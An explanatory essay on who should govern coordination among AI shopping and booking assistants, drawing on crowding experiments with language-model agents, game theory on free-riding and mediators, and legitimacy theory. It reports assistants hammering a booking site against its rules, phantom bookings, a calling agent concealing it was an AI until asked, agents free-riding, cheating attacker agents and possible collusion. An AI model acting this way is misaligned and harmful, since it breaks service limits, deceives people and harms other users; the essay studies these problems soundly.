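# Who Should Set the Rules of Coordination Among AI Assistants

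## Why AI assistants need shared rules

An AI assistant is an AI system that acts for one user, for example by booking, buying, choosing a route or negotiating. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an assistant has its own browser and can complete an errand online. Several came on the market in autumn 2026, including Muse from Meta, dots from OpenAI and Instinct from a startup of the same name. They check people in for flights, look for tickets to sold-out concerts and arrange dinners, and more than ten million people downloaded Muse in little over a month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*.

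Each assistant works for its own user, but the things users want are often scarce. When many assistants go for the same road, restaurant table or charging slot at once, they can leave nearly everybody worse off even though each did its job. Shared rules can prevent some of that, but somebody has to write them, run the system and deal with cheats. The four obvious candidates are a regulated public utility, an independent nonprofit, a consortium of companies, and whichever platform already dominates the market. The right choice depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

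### Reasonable errands

*Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a column in The Indian Express, describes trying to get a table at Sun Moon Studio, a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland, California. Booking by hand never worked because other people took every slot immediately, so the columnist asked the assistants Muse and dots to watch for an opening. Both failed repeatedly before dots got a table for late November. This is a reasonable thing to ask of an assistant, but it stops working once everyone asks, because there are still only twelve seats. The extra assistants just add traffic to the booking site and crowd out people who still book by hand.

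In September 2026 an Israeli venture capital investor asked the AI assistant Instinct for a table at a sought-after Manhattan steakhouse. The assistant queried the booking service Resy about 200 times an hour, and every 0.4 seconds when new tables opened. Resy blocked his account, as ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* recounts, and he found out only when he tried to book a dinner with his parents. New York restaurant owners also complain of automated bookings that fall through or carry the wrong number of guests, such as a table for five when two people turn up. British restaurateurs also report trouble with automated requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

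*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software adjusts to demand that isn't there. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, while restaurants that are full on paper have empty tables. Every system has done exactly what its designers asked, so testing the systems one at a time could not have prevented the problem. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats this as a question of accountability, namely who answers for a harmful outcome that no single agent chose.

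The problem is still small. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the week of Halloween 2026, outside assistants booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined. Ordering an Uber by hand takes a median of 50 seconds, so delegating it saves little time. The trouble appears first where supply is very limited and becomes available at a known minute. Whether it spreads to roads and power grids depends on how many people let assistants make those choices for them, and so far the evidence on that kind of crowding comes from experiments.

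### Fifty drivers and one sentence

The most detailed of these experiments is the commuting game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Each morning, 50 AI agents chose between two identical roads to work, without knowing what the others would pick. Travel time rose linearly with the share of drivers on a road, from about 20 minutes when it was nearly empty to 100 when everyone took it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent was a separate call to OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning switched off. Its prompt contained the rules, its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and a traffic broadcast, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

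The team compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Morning broadcast | What the 50 agents did | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Almost all changed roads every morning, together | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | Swung back and forth, less violently | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Stayed close to an even split | 64 min |
| The same tip plus a warning | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 min |

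An even split gives 60 minutes, and fifty drivers tossing coins would average 60.8. The coins beat the agents under every broadcast.

The one-sentence warning told drivers that many others would probably see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. That is sensible advice for one driver, but all fifty received it. Nearly all of them stayed put to avoid a rush that never came, and the recommended road remained almost empty. At a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed 26.4 minutes, saving about 69, yet hardly any switched. All ten runs continued to round 100, and none got out of the jam.

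The direction of the effect generalises better than its size. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, but this added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini with some reasoning switched on averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and never settled on one road. Better models may not avoid the problem, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, settled on one road even when it got the bare tip (92 minutes). The game is also simple, and a prompt that tells every agent to think about the others may encourage this second-guessing.

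People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 participants in twelve groups of 20, and gave half the groups the travel times and the other half the tip with the warning. Average times were about 62 minutes under both conditions. Some players habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. Ezaki and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, though their design doesn't isolate it. Copies of one model vary much less in this way.

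The team then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, with a further 240 participants, all under the tip and the warning. With 5 agents in the group, everyone averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people had noticed which road stayed clear and took it. The whole group averaged 71 minutes, far better than the 96 of an all-agent group, but that average doesn't show how much longer the agents' trips were than the people's. This was a game, and the agents had no real users. If the pattern carried over to real commuting, though, the people who had delegated the choice to agents would be the ones stuck in traffic.

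*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, moved the problem from roads to computer servers. Nine agents each had one job left to run and one chance to run it. One server could take six jobs and the other two, so eight of the nine could finish. Once the agents learned that the bigger server was working again, four of the five models sent nearly every job there. Six jobs finished and the smaller server sat idle. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna how many agents were competing did not remove the crowding.

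Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions attached, helped in two models. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sol did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none. Different numbers barely changed the results for Haiku and Luna. So this kind of crowding can take very little effort to fix, but somebody outside the group has to hand out the numbers.

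Scarcity also affects how well agents share a resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, populations of varied, learning agents overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. Above about half, they almost never overloaded it. Johnson's example is seven electric cars sharing either two charging stations or five. The models were very small, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and did no reasoning about the game, so the crossover point is weak evidence about Muse or dots. The simplest population's good result also depended on an outsider who knew the capacity, because its agents in effect chose at random, with odds the outsider had set to match that capacity.

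In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while random choice would have overloaded it in roughly 26 to 31%. The groups had only three or four agents, the comparison between larger and smaller models was not fully controlled, and the models are now old.

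Assistants often have no way to sort this out among themselves. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes many people's assistants sharing an online service that caps requests. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on fair use, so each can only grab or hold back. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each aim to keep their own electricity on, and none is instructed to protect a shared reserve. The paper studies a failure in which they draw the reserve down so far that all four get worse service later.

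### When nobody has made a mistake

In the commuting game, the agents served their users worse than a coin flip would have. A harder problem arises when every assistant chooses correctly and the result is still bad. Showing this requires an example with two different roads.

Suppose each assistant chooses one of two roads for its user. Road A always takes 60 minutes, and Road B takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of users on it. (Economists usually credit this example to Arthur Pigou.) B is never slower than A, so an assistant looking after its own user picks B, however clever it is. When every assistant does this, x is 1 and everyone's trip takes 60 minutes.

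Now suppose a share x of users stays on B and the rest take A. The average travel time is 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. Users on B then need 30 minutes and those on A need 60, so the average is 45 minutes, a quarter less than when everyone took B. Nobody's trip is longer than before, but only the users on B save time.

The users on A also have a constant reason to defect. With 100 users split evenly between the roads, a user who switches from A to B travels for 30.6 minutes instead of 60. That user saves 29.4 minutes but adds 0.6 minutes to the trip of each of the 50 people already on B, or 30 minutes in all. If enough users switch, B fills up and everyone's trip takes 60 minutes again. The same can happen when some users stay outside the scheme altogether.

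Random numbers alone don't solve this problem. In the server game, going to the idle machine was in an agent's own interest, so a suggestion was enough. Here, an assistant that draws road A would serve its user better by ignoring the draw. Someone has to decide who gets the fast road, and that decision has to be binding.

There are many ways to decide who gets a place on B. Users could alternate, so that each averages 45 minutes over two days, but that doesn't help someone who has a hospital appointment on their slower day. A daily lottery needs no record of whose turn it is, but some people will lose often in a given month. Selling places favours people with money, and someone must decide who keeps the proceeds. Giving priority to urgent trips has the most appeal, but it stops working once every assistant reports that its user's trip is urgent. All of these methods can produce the same 45-minute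 average, but they differ in who waits.

### Three kinds of rule

Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that what populations of AI agents achieve depends on the institutions governing their interactions as well as on the individual models. "Institutions" is a broad term, and for assistants it is useful to separate three kinds of rule.

An interface rule covers how assistants identify themselves and exchange messages. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a booking call from an almost human voice that said it was an AI only when he asked. An interface rule could require assistants to disclose this at the start of a call.

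A conduct rule covers what an assistant may not do, such as making bookings it will not use or sending a website a request every 0.4 seconds. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book coveted restaurant tables. Two years later, in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) was still asking whether the new AI apps were legal.

An allocation rule settles which users get a scarce thing and which wait or go without. Alternate days on road B would be one.

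Who decides matters least for interface rules. Almost everyone gains from a common way to exchange messages, and most would rather have a slightly inferior standard than several competing ones. A user whose assistant had to adopt another company's message format would probably never notice. The choice can still affect competition, however. Meta has arranged with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet for Muse to work more smoothly with their sites and apps. If such private arrangements became the norm, a smaller company's assistant could find it harder to get the same access.

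Conduct rules cause more friction because they take an advantage away from users of the most aggressive assistants. They also need a threshold, which can be hard to set. Two hundred queries an hour looks excessive, but twenty is harder to judge. Still, most users can accept a limit on their own assistant if everyone else's has the same limit.

Allocation rules involve no such exchange on the day. When one user gets a place on road B, another user goes without it, and no fact about traffic settles which of them should have it. The effects can also accumulate. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) warns that the power to allocate can create lasting differences between agents even when nobody intended to treat them unequally, and that coordination procedures can themselves become sources of authority. The question of what gives a body the right to decide therefore matters most for allocation rules.

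Milder kinds of rule can also affect allocation without appearing to. Strauss now answers the phone himself every day from 11 am, and other British restaurants are moving back to phone bookings to keep assistants out. This seems to be a conduct rule against bots, but it also gives more tables to people who are free to ring at that time.

An operator can steer users just by choosing what to tell them. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues got the lowest average travel time, 65 minutes, by sending a warning to five agents and plain travel times to the other fifteen, compared with 71 minutes when all twenty got the travel times. An operator that copied this would be deciding which users to steer away from the emptier road, and it could describe that as a traffic bulletin.

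### Four tasks, and who might do them

Rules also involve four separate tasks, because a rule must be written, operated and enforced, and disputes about it must be judged. In the two-road example, writing the rule means choosing alternate days over a lottery. Operating it means sending the right half of the users to each road every morning and keeping the record. Enforcing it means noticing when an assistant takes road B on its day for road A, and responding. Judging disputes means hearing a user who says the record is wrong. The rule-setter is the body that writes the rule, and the operator is the body that runs the system day to day. They can be different bodies, but in the steakhouse case Resy was both. It set the ban on outside bots, ran the booking system, blocked the investor's account and later restored it.

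Putting a rule in an assistant's instructions may not be enough to enforce it. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that constraints in a prompt do not bind in the way institutions do. The server experiment gives a small example. When Ezaki and colleagues told every agent which server to use according to its random number, Sol and Haiku complied exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. With Luna, the full instruction worked no better than one that directed only some of the agents and left the rest to choose. These agents had no reason to cheat, unlike an assistant whose user is late for work and stuck on road A.

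*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) contrasts two settings. In one, assistants meet on the open internet with no common protocol and no way to resolve disputes. In the other, agents use a platform that specifies protocols, enforces disclosure and penalises manipulation. Other bodies could also set and enforce such rules.

A regulated public utility is a publicly or privately owned organisation that provides an essential service to everyone, on terms that a public regulator supervises. Electricity networks work this way in many countries.

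An independent nonprofit operator has no shareholders to pay and no assistant of its own to favour. Its charter commits it to running the coordination system for the people who depend on it.

In an industry consortium, the companies that build assistants, or the businesses those assistants deal with, agree on rules and bind themselves to follow them.

A dominant platform is a company that so many users and businesses depend on that its terms of service become everyone's rules. Resy comes close to this for certain New York restaurants. Diners who want to book through it have to accept its ban on outside bots or try phoning the restaurant.

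## Voluntary participation and the free-rider problem

No matter who sets the rules, they are useful only if assistants take part. If no law forces them to, assistants will mostly take part when it benefits their users or the companies that build them, and whether it does depends on what they are joining.

An assistant usually benefits from joining a shared interface. If most restaurants accept bookings in one message format, an assistant that uses it can book at most restaurants without having to phone. Every new user makes the format more useful to the next one. Getting started is hard because the first assistant to adopt a format finds hardly any restaurants using it, but once the format has spread, nobody gains by dropping it.

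When an assistant holds back, the benefit goes mostly to others. An assistant that stops querying a restaurant booking site several times a second makes the site work better for others but gets its own user fewer tables. Its user would do best if all the other assistants held back and this one carried on. A free rider benefits from others' restraint without practising it. An assistant that simply does its best for its user will free-ride by default, without any ill will.

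### A road scheme that anyone can leave

The two-road example shows how strong the incentive to free-ride is. Road A always takes 60 minutes, and road B takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of users on it. Suppose a share m of all users joins a scheme whose operator picks each member's road every morning to minimize members' average travel time. Everyone else takes B.

Let y be the share of all users who are members and travel on B. Road B then carries 1 − m + y of the users, so a trip on it takes 60(1 − m + y) minutes. Counting all users together as 1, the members' travel time adds up to

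60(m − y) + 60y(1 − m + y) = 60m − 60y(m − y).

The operator maximizes y(m − y) by setting y to half of m, so it sends half its members to each road. Road B then carries 1 − m/2 of the users and takes 60 − 30m minutes, which is every outsider's travel time. Members take A on half of the mornings and B on the other half, so they average 60 − 15m minutes.

| Share who join (m) | Members' average | Outsiders' trip | Saved by leaving |
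|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57 min | 54 min | 3 min |
| 0.6 | 51 min | 42 min | 9 min |
| 1 | 45 min | 30 min | 15 min |

(In the last row, the outsider is a single user who has just left.)

The scheme helps everybody, but it helps outsiders twice as much as members. A member too small to affect the traffic saves 15m minutes by leaving, so the incentive to leave is greatest when the scheme works best. The gain from leaving shrinks as people leave, but it doesn't disappear until almost nobody remains. With 100 users, members keep leaving until only two remain, and these two save 18 seconds each on average. They stay because the scheme would end if either left.

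The scheme can achieve most of its benefit without universal membership. With 60% of users in the scheme, the average trip across all users takes 47.4 minutes, which achieves 84% of the possible time saving. But the 60% have no reason to stay while the other 40% get to work nine minutes sooner.

### Companies with many users

The calculation is different for a company that chooses for many people. Suppose one provider's assistants serve 60% of users and it coordinates them by itself. Its users average 51 minutes instead of 60. Outsiders average 42, but the provider can't get its own users that time by ending the coordination, because road B is fast only while many of its users stay off it. If the provider stopped, everyone would be back to 60 minutes. A provider with 2% of users could save them only 18 seconds each, which would hardly justify the cost of the software.

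Several providers can do this without any agreement. When a provider moves one of its users from A to B, that user gains, but the provider's other users on B lose a little. The provider will stop moving users when the two effects balance. With n equal providers, this leaves a share n/(n + 1) of all users on road B. The average time is then 46.7 minutes with two providers, 51.7 with five and 55 with ten. A market with a few big providers can therefore get a good part of the benefit without a shared scheme.

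Getting the rest is harder. If five equal providers joined one scheme, everyone would average 45 minutes. But if one left and sent all its users down road B, its users would take 36 minutes, while those of the other four would average 48. In general, a provider with a share s of all users gains by leaving a scheme of size m whenever s is less than half of m. A provider can therefore be big enough to coordinate its own users but still gain by leaving a joint scheme.

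Even the provider with 60% can lose users, because anyone who switches to a rival's assistant cuts their average trip from 51 minutes to 42. It is also odd for a personal assistant to ask half its users, on any given morning, to take a slower road for the sake of the other half.

### Delegating to a mediator

In game theory, a mediator can make joining worthwhile. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for those who choose to delegate their decision to it. It can't make anyone delegate, but it can vary its actions according to who has delegated. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives the standard account.

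The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

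Now add a mediator with a published plan. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. The first player's points are then:

| First player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The mediator cooperates only when every player delegates to it, so a free rider has nobody to exploit. Delegating never scores less than defecting, and it scores more when the other player delegates too.

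A single mediator with one plan avoids two problems that can arise when players instead make conditional promises to each other. First, the promises may be incompatible. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Second, the promises may leave the outcome undecided. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect.

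The idea extends well beyond two players. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises the theory for symmetric games, in which all players face the same choices and payoffs. Every such game has a mediator that achieves the best total result and that nobody gains by leaving alone. In the two-road game, which is symmetric, the mediator could split users evenly when all of them delegate and send all its members down road B when anyone stays out. A user who left would then face a 60-minute trip on either road, instead of the 45-minute average for members. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, describe routing mediators whose fair and efficient outcomes survive even when groups of users leave together.

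### Why the threat is fragile

With 100 users, if one person stayed out, the mediator would put the other 99 on road B. The outsider would lose about 30 minutes. The other 99 would each lose nearly 15 minutes, about 24 hours in total, compared with carrying on without the outsider. Suppose each assistant delegates on 99 days out of 100 and fails on the other because of a software fault or a flat battery. Two users would both delegate on 98% of days, but a hundred would all do so on only 37%. A thousand would all delegate about one day in 23,000, so the mediator would be punishing people almost every day.

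A more forgiving plan could tolerate some outsiders and punish only if membership fell below, say, 90%. But then a user could leave a full scheme without setting off punishment, and every user would like to be among the 10% outside it.

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, make much the same complaint about punishment, using restaurant bookings as their example. If one diner refuses to let the platform choose a restaurant, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to the restaurant that diner picked. The diner probably doesn't get a table, and neither do most of the people who let the platform choose. So unlike in the two-player case, delegating can leave a user worse off than having no mediator.

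Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, drops the threat. Each player states what it would do on its own and whether it wants to delegate. The mediator works out what each delegating player would get if everyone did as stated. It then chooses the actions that give those players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than that. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both say "defect" and both delegate would get 1 point each by defecting, so the mediator has them cooperate and they get 2 each. With two players, delegating is never worse than acting alone.

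McAleer and colleagues note that with more players, staying out can sometimes be the better choice. In the two-road game, if everyone states B, each member would need 60 minutes without the mediator. The Pareto mediator can move half of the members to A, where they still need 60 minutes, which gives the others a faster trip. This is the voluntary scheme described above, so an outsider again needs 60 − 30m minutes, while a member averages 60 − 15m. No member is worse off than without the mediator, but drivers still have a reason to stay out and free ride.

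Safety matters a lot when users are still learning whom to trust. McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators on simple learning programs. In random games, the punishing mediator kept up with the Pareto mediator only when there were two players with two actions each. In a game where two agents shared a river that needed cleaning, they learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. When one agent tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other usually hadn't, and both did badly.

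They also built a booking game with 300 restaurants, using Yelp reviews from Massachusetts to predict what each diner would like. When the predictions were right, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When diners' hidden tastes mattered more than the predictions, the mediator did much better, because diners it would have served badly chose for themselves. An operator that relies on volunteers finds out when it is serving them badly, because they stop delegating.

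Another approach is to require longer commitments. Ivanov and colleagues trained agents and a mediator together, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power to help. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total welfare, agents sometimes refused to commit or exploited those who did, so the researchers had to build the agents' own incentives into the mediator's training. In the road scheme, users might have to join for a month at a time, so that nobody could drop out only on the mornings they were assigned road A.

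### What AI agents do

All this assumes that agents free-ride when it pays. Some AI models did not, at least in one early experiment. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. An agent's payoff was therefore

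(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N,

where c was its own contribution and N the number of agents sharing the pot. With all seven in one group, a token in the pot returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, although it was worth 1.6 to the group. Agents could also choose each round between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions.

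Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, produced no free riders. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode less often, at about 30% of the time on its high setting, 7% on low and never on medium. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting each come from a single run.

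Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully explain free-riding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran six models through four games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, including the two that did no reasoning. GPT-4o never free-rode in the earlier study, but did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s three-player public goods game. The most notable of several differences between the games is that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told each one to maximise its own points. An assistant working for one user is closer to the second case.

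Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that let agents play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, delegate to a mediator, or sign a contract under which players paid each other depending on what they did. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the calculated result if users gradually moved to the models that scored best.

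| Mechanism | Mixed group of models | After users switch to better scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partner's record visible | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first row is bad news for schemes that rely on goodwill, since what little cooperation existed disappeared as users moved to better-scoring models. With a mediator or a contract, the same pressure increased cooperation, because the models that used the mechanism badly lost users. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation, although reputation needs a long and detailed record to do so. The proof doesn't rule out worse results. Everyone defecting is also stable, so even a good mediator can go unused.

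Mediation did much worse in the game with more players, which the averages don't show. In the mixed group, it recovered 83% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but 47% in the three-player public goods game. Contracts recovered 84% and 88% in the same two games. The games also differ in other ways, and GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Still, mediation already looked less reliable with one extra player, and a road can have thousands of users.

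Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt as a check. In this game, cooperating is the best choice as long as the others cooperate too, much like adopting a shared message format. Without any mechanism, the models averaged 3.67 points at first and 5.00 after users switched to better scorers, the most that any version of the game yielded. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same process lowered their average to 1 point, which is what each player gets when everyone defects. So interface rules may spread by themselves once enough assistants follow them, while restraint needs a mechanism to sustain it.

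### Trading under attack

Ng and Shen (2026) tested a messier setting in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bargained in plain language and could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen ran this market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules, adding attackers that always cheated until there were 16 by round 151.

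The market with a mediator did best, with honest traders scoring 1,556 in total, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other. If both sides delegated a trade, the mediator carried it out and neither could cheat. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades. It was free and took one action to use, whereas contracts needed several steps and cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. The worst result, 685, came from letting agents pay to punish cheats. The punisher paid but everyone benefited, so agents left punishing to others. Schemes that rely on members to enforce the rules can therefore create a second free-rider problem.

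Ng and Shen then wrote prompts for smarter attackers that spread rumours about honest traders and wasted their time with false offers. The most effective of six versions cut the honest traders' score by 13.3%, to 1,350. This result offers limited reassurance because they ran each condition only once, and the first version of the smart attacker raised the score by 14%. Chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect of the strongest attack.

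Mediation might also be expected to do better in this market than on a road. The mediator handled trades between two parties, and an agent that stayed out got nothing from other agents' mediated trades. A driver who stays out of mediation can still use a road that others have left clear.

Many coordination problems among assistants fall between the two. A booking site can refuse assistants that ignore its limits, so it can make access to tables conditional on restraint. An operator with nothing to withhold has to rely on threats, goodwill or, if one exists, a legal duty to take part.

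### Founding an institution together

Proposals for mediators assume that somebody has already set one up. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (2000) asked whether people would come together to bargain in the first place. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal. Dixit and Olson added an earlier step, in which each person decides separately whether to take part. Even if those who take part then bargain perfectly and at no cost, a worthwhile project can fail because each person hopes that enough others will turn up. People have a reason to take part only if the project would collapse without them, which is true of almost nobody in a large group.

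This favours schemes that companies join over schemes that users join. Suppose the same five equal providers agree that the scheme will start only if all five sign. Each then knows that if it refuses, its users will average 51.7 minutes instead of 45, so all five should sign. But if one refuses anyway, the other four would do better to go ahead without it, because their users would average 48 minutes instead of 51.7. Users of the provider that refused would average 36, so a provider that expects the others to give in has an incentive to refuse.

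People may be less willing to tolerate free riders than self-interest would predict. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let small groups form an institution that would make its members contribute. Joining was voluntary, and the members then voted on whether to bring the institution into force. Purely self-interested players could have accepted an institution that covered only some of the group. Most of the institutions that participants formed covered everyone, and members often voted against one that would have left a free rider outside, even though they lost money by doing so. Their willingness to take that loss made the threat to reject a partial institution believable.

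People can also come to accept strict rules after trying the alternative. In an earlier experiment, on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based theirs, people could choose between groups with and without sanctions. Many began in the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93% had moved to the group with them. The AI models that cooperated best also preferred the sanctioning group, and Llama 3.3 chose it over 99% of the time. But the people punished more often than they rewarded, while the models used rewards almost exclusively. Nobody has shown that this approach would deter an assistant whose provider had decided to cheat.

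### Conditions outside the laboratory

In all these games, the mediator moves for any player who delegates, so a player can't pretend to delegate and then do something else. A driver can pretend to delegate and then take a different road. The mediator also knows who has delegated, while a road operator would have to work out which cars on B belonged to outsiders and which to members using their turn.

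The players in each game also mostly face the same stakes and know them in advance, but real users' stakes vary. Someone whose office is on road B will never want to take A, and under the strict mediator's plan that one person would give everyone else a 60-minute trip. A provider also has its own stakes, such as market share or the cost of the software, which a game scored in minutes or points leaves out.

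Cooperation among the players isn't always good for everybody else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion. For example, assistants that can agree not to flood a restaurant with requests, which helps the restaurant, could also form a buyers' cartel by agreeing never to accept its full price.

In the laboratory, the mediator is neutral, costs nothing to run and follows its published plan. In *CoopEval*, the two or three players also chose that plan by vote. With a million users, some organisation has to write the plan, including how many outsiders to tolerate and how harshly to treat everyone when there are more than that.

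## Legitimacy, accountability and capture

Suppose an organisation offers to write that plan. Some users will wait longer because of its decisions, and they may well ask what right it has to decide. It can reply that it controls the road, that most people don't mind, or that traffic has improved. All three claims could be true without giving anyone a duty to obey.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) describes legitimacy as the right to make rules for others and to penalize people who break them. The people under those rules also have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even if they dislike a particular rule. For example, if a legitimate body chose alternate days, a driver who would have preferred a lottery for road B still has a reason to take her turn on road A.

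### Power, acceptance and good results

Power is the easiest thing to tell apart from legitimacy. Resy had the power to block the Israeli investor's account whether or not it had any right to. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) gives the example of blackmailing someone into eating bean sprouts, which nobody would call authority.

Acceptance causes more confusion because "legitimate" also has a sociological meaning, in which a body is legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule. They can be wrong about that, but their belief still matters in practice. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a coordination scheme works only while those involved keep accepting it. Once they see it as illegitimate, they resist it, work around it or withdraw.

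Good results aren't enough for legitimacy either. If a hacker broke into every navigation system in a city and split the traffic evenly between the two roads, the average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 45, but the hacker would have gained no right to continue.

Justice is a higher standard than legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for keeping the two standards separate. First, people disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only fully just institutions, they could hardly ever support the same one. Second, making the world more just requires working institutions, and people who insisted on full justice would have to abandon them whenever they fell short.

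Some rules barely raise the question of legitimacy. Once a country has chosen which side of the road to drive on, nearly everyone wants to comply and hardly anyone minds which side it is. Many interface rules are like this, but allocation rules are not.

### A driver without an assistant

Three common grounds for a right to rule are consent, usefulness to the people who obey, and fair procedure. A good test of each is whether it applies to someone who has no assistant but shares the road with people who do.

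Suppose 10 of the 100 drivers in the two-road example have no assistant. The rule-setter opens road B only to members of the scheme whose turn it is, so these 10 always take road A. The operator still puts 50 drivers on B, all of them members. A trip takes 30 minutes on B and 60 on A, so members average about 43 minutes. A driver without an assistant needs 60 minutes every day, which is no more than she needed before the scheme began, but she has lost access to road B.

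### Consent

The argument from consent has three premises: people can bind themselves by agreeing, their agreement counts only if they had a real choice, and it binds only those who gave it. If a user freely joins the road scheme knowing how it works, she has little ground for complaint when the operator sends her down road A.

The main objection is that many choices aren't real. Buchanan and Keohane argue that staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would harm a small democratic country so much that its membership is hardly voluntary. A user is in a similar position if every restaurant she likes takes bookings through the same system. Reasonable people disagree about how bad the consequences of refusing can be before agreement no longer counts as voluntary.

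Consent also weakens as it passes through intermediaries. A user accepts her assistant's terms, the provider accepts the scheme's terms, and the scheme leaves the details to an operator, so it would be a stretch to say that the user agreed to this morning's split between the roads.

The driver without an assistant has not agreed to anything. The rule-setter closed road B to her, which adds about 17 minutes to each trip unless she joins the scheme. A defender of the scheme might say that she is free to get an assistant and join, but if she does so to avoid the delay, her agreement is little evidence that the rule-setter had the right to close the road.

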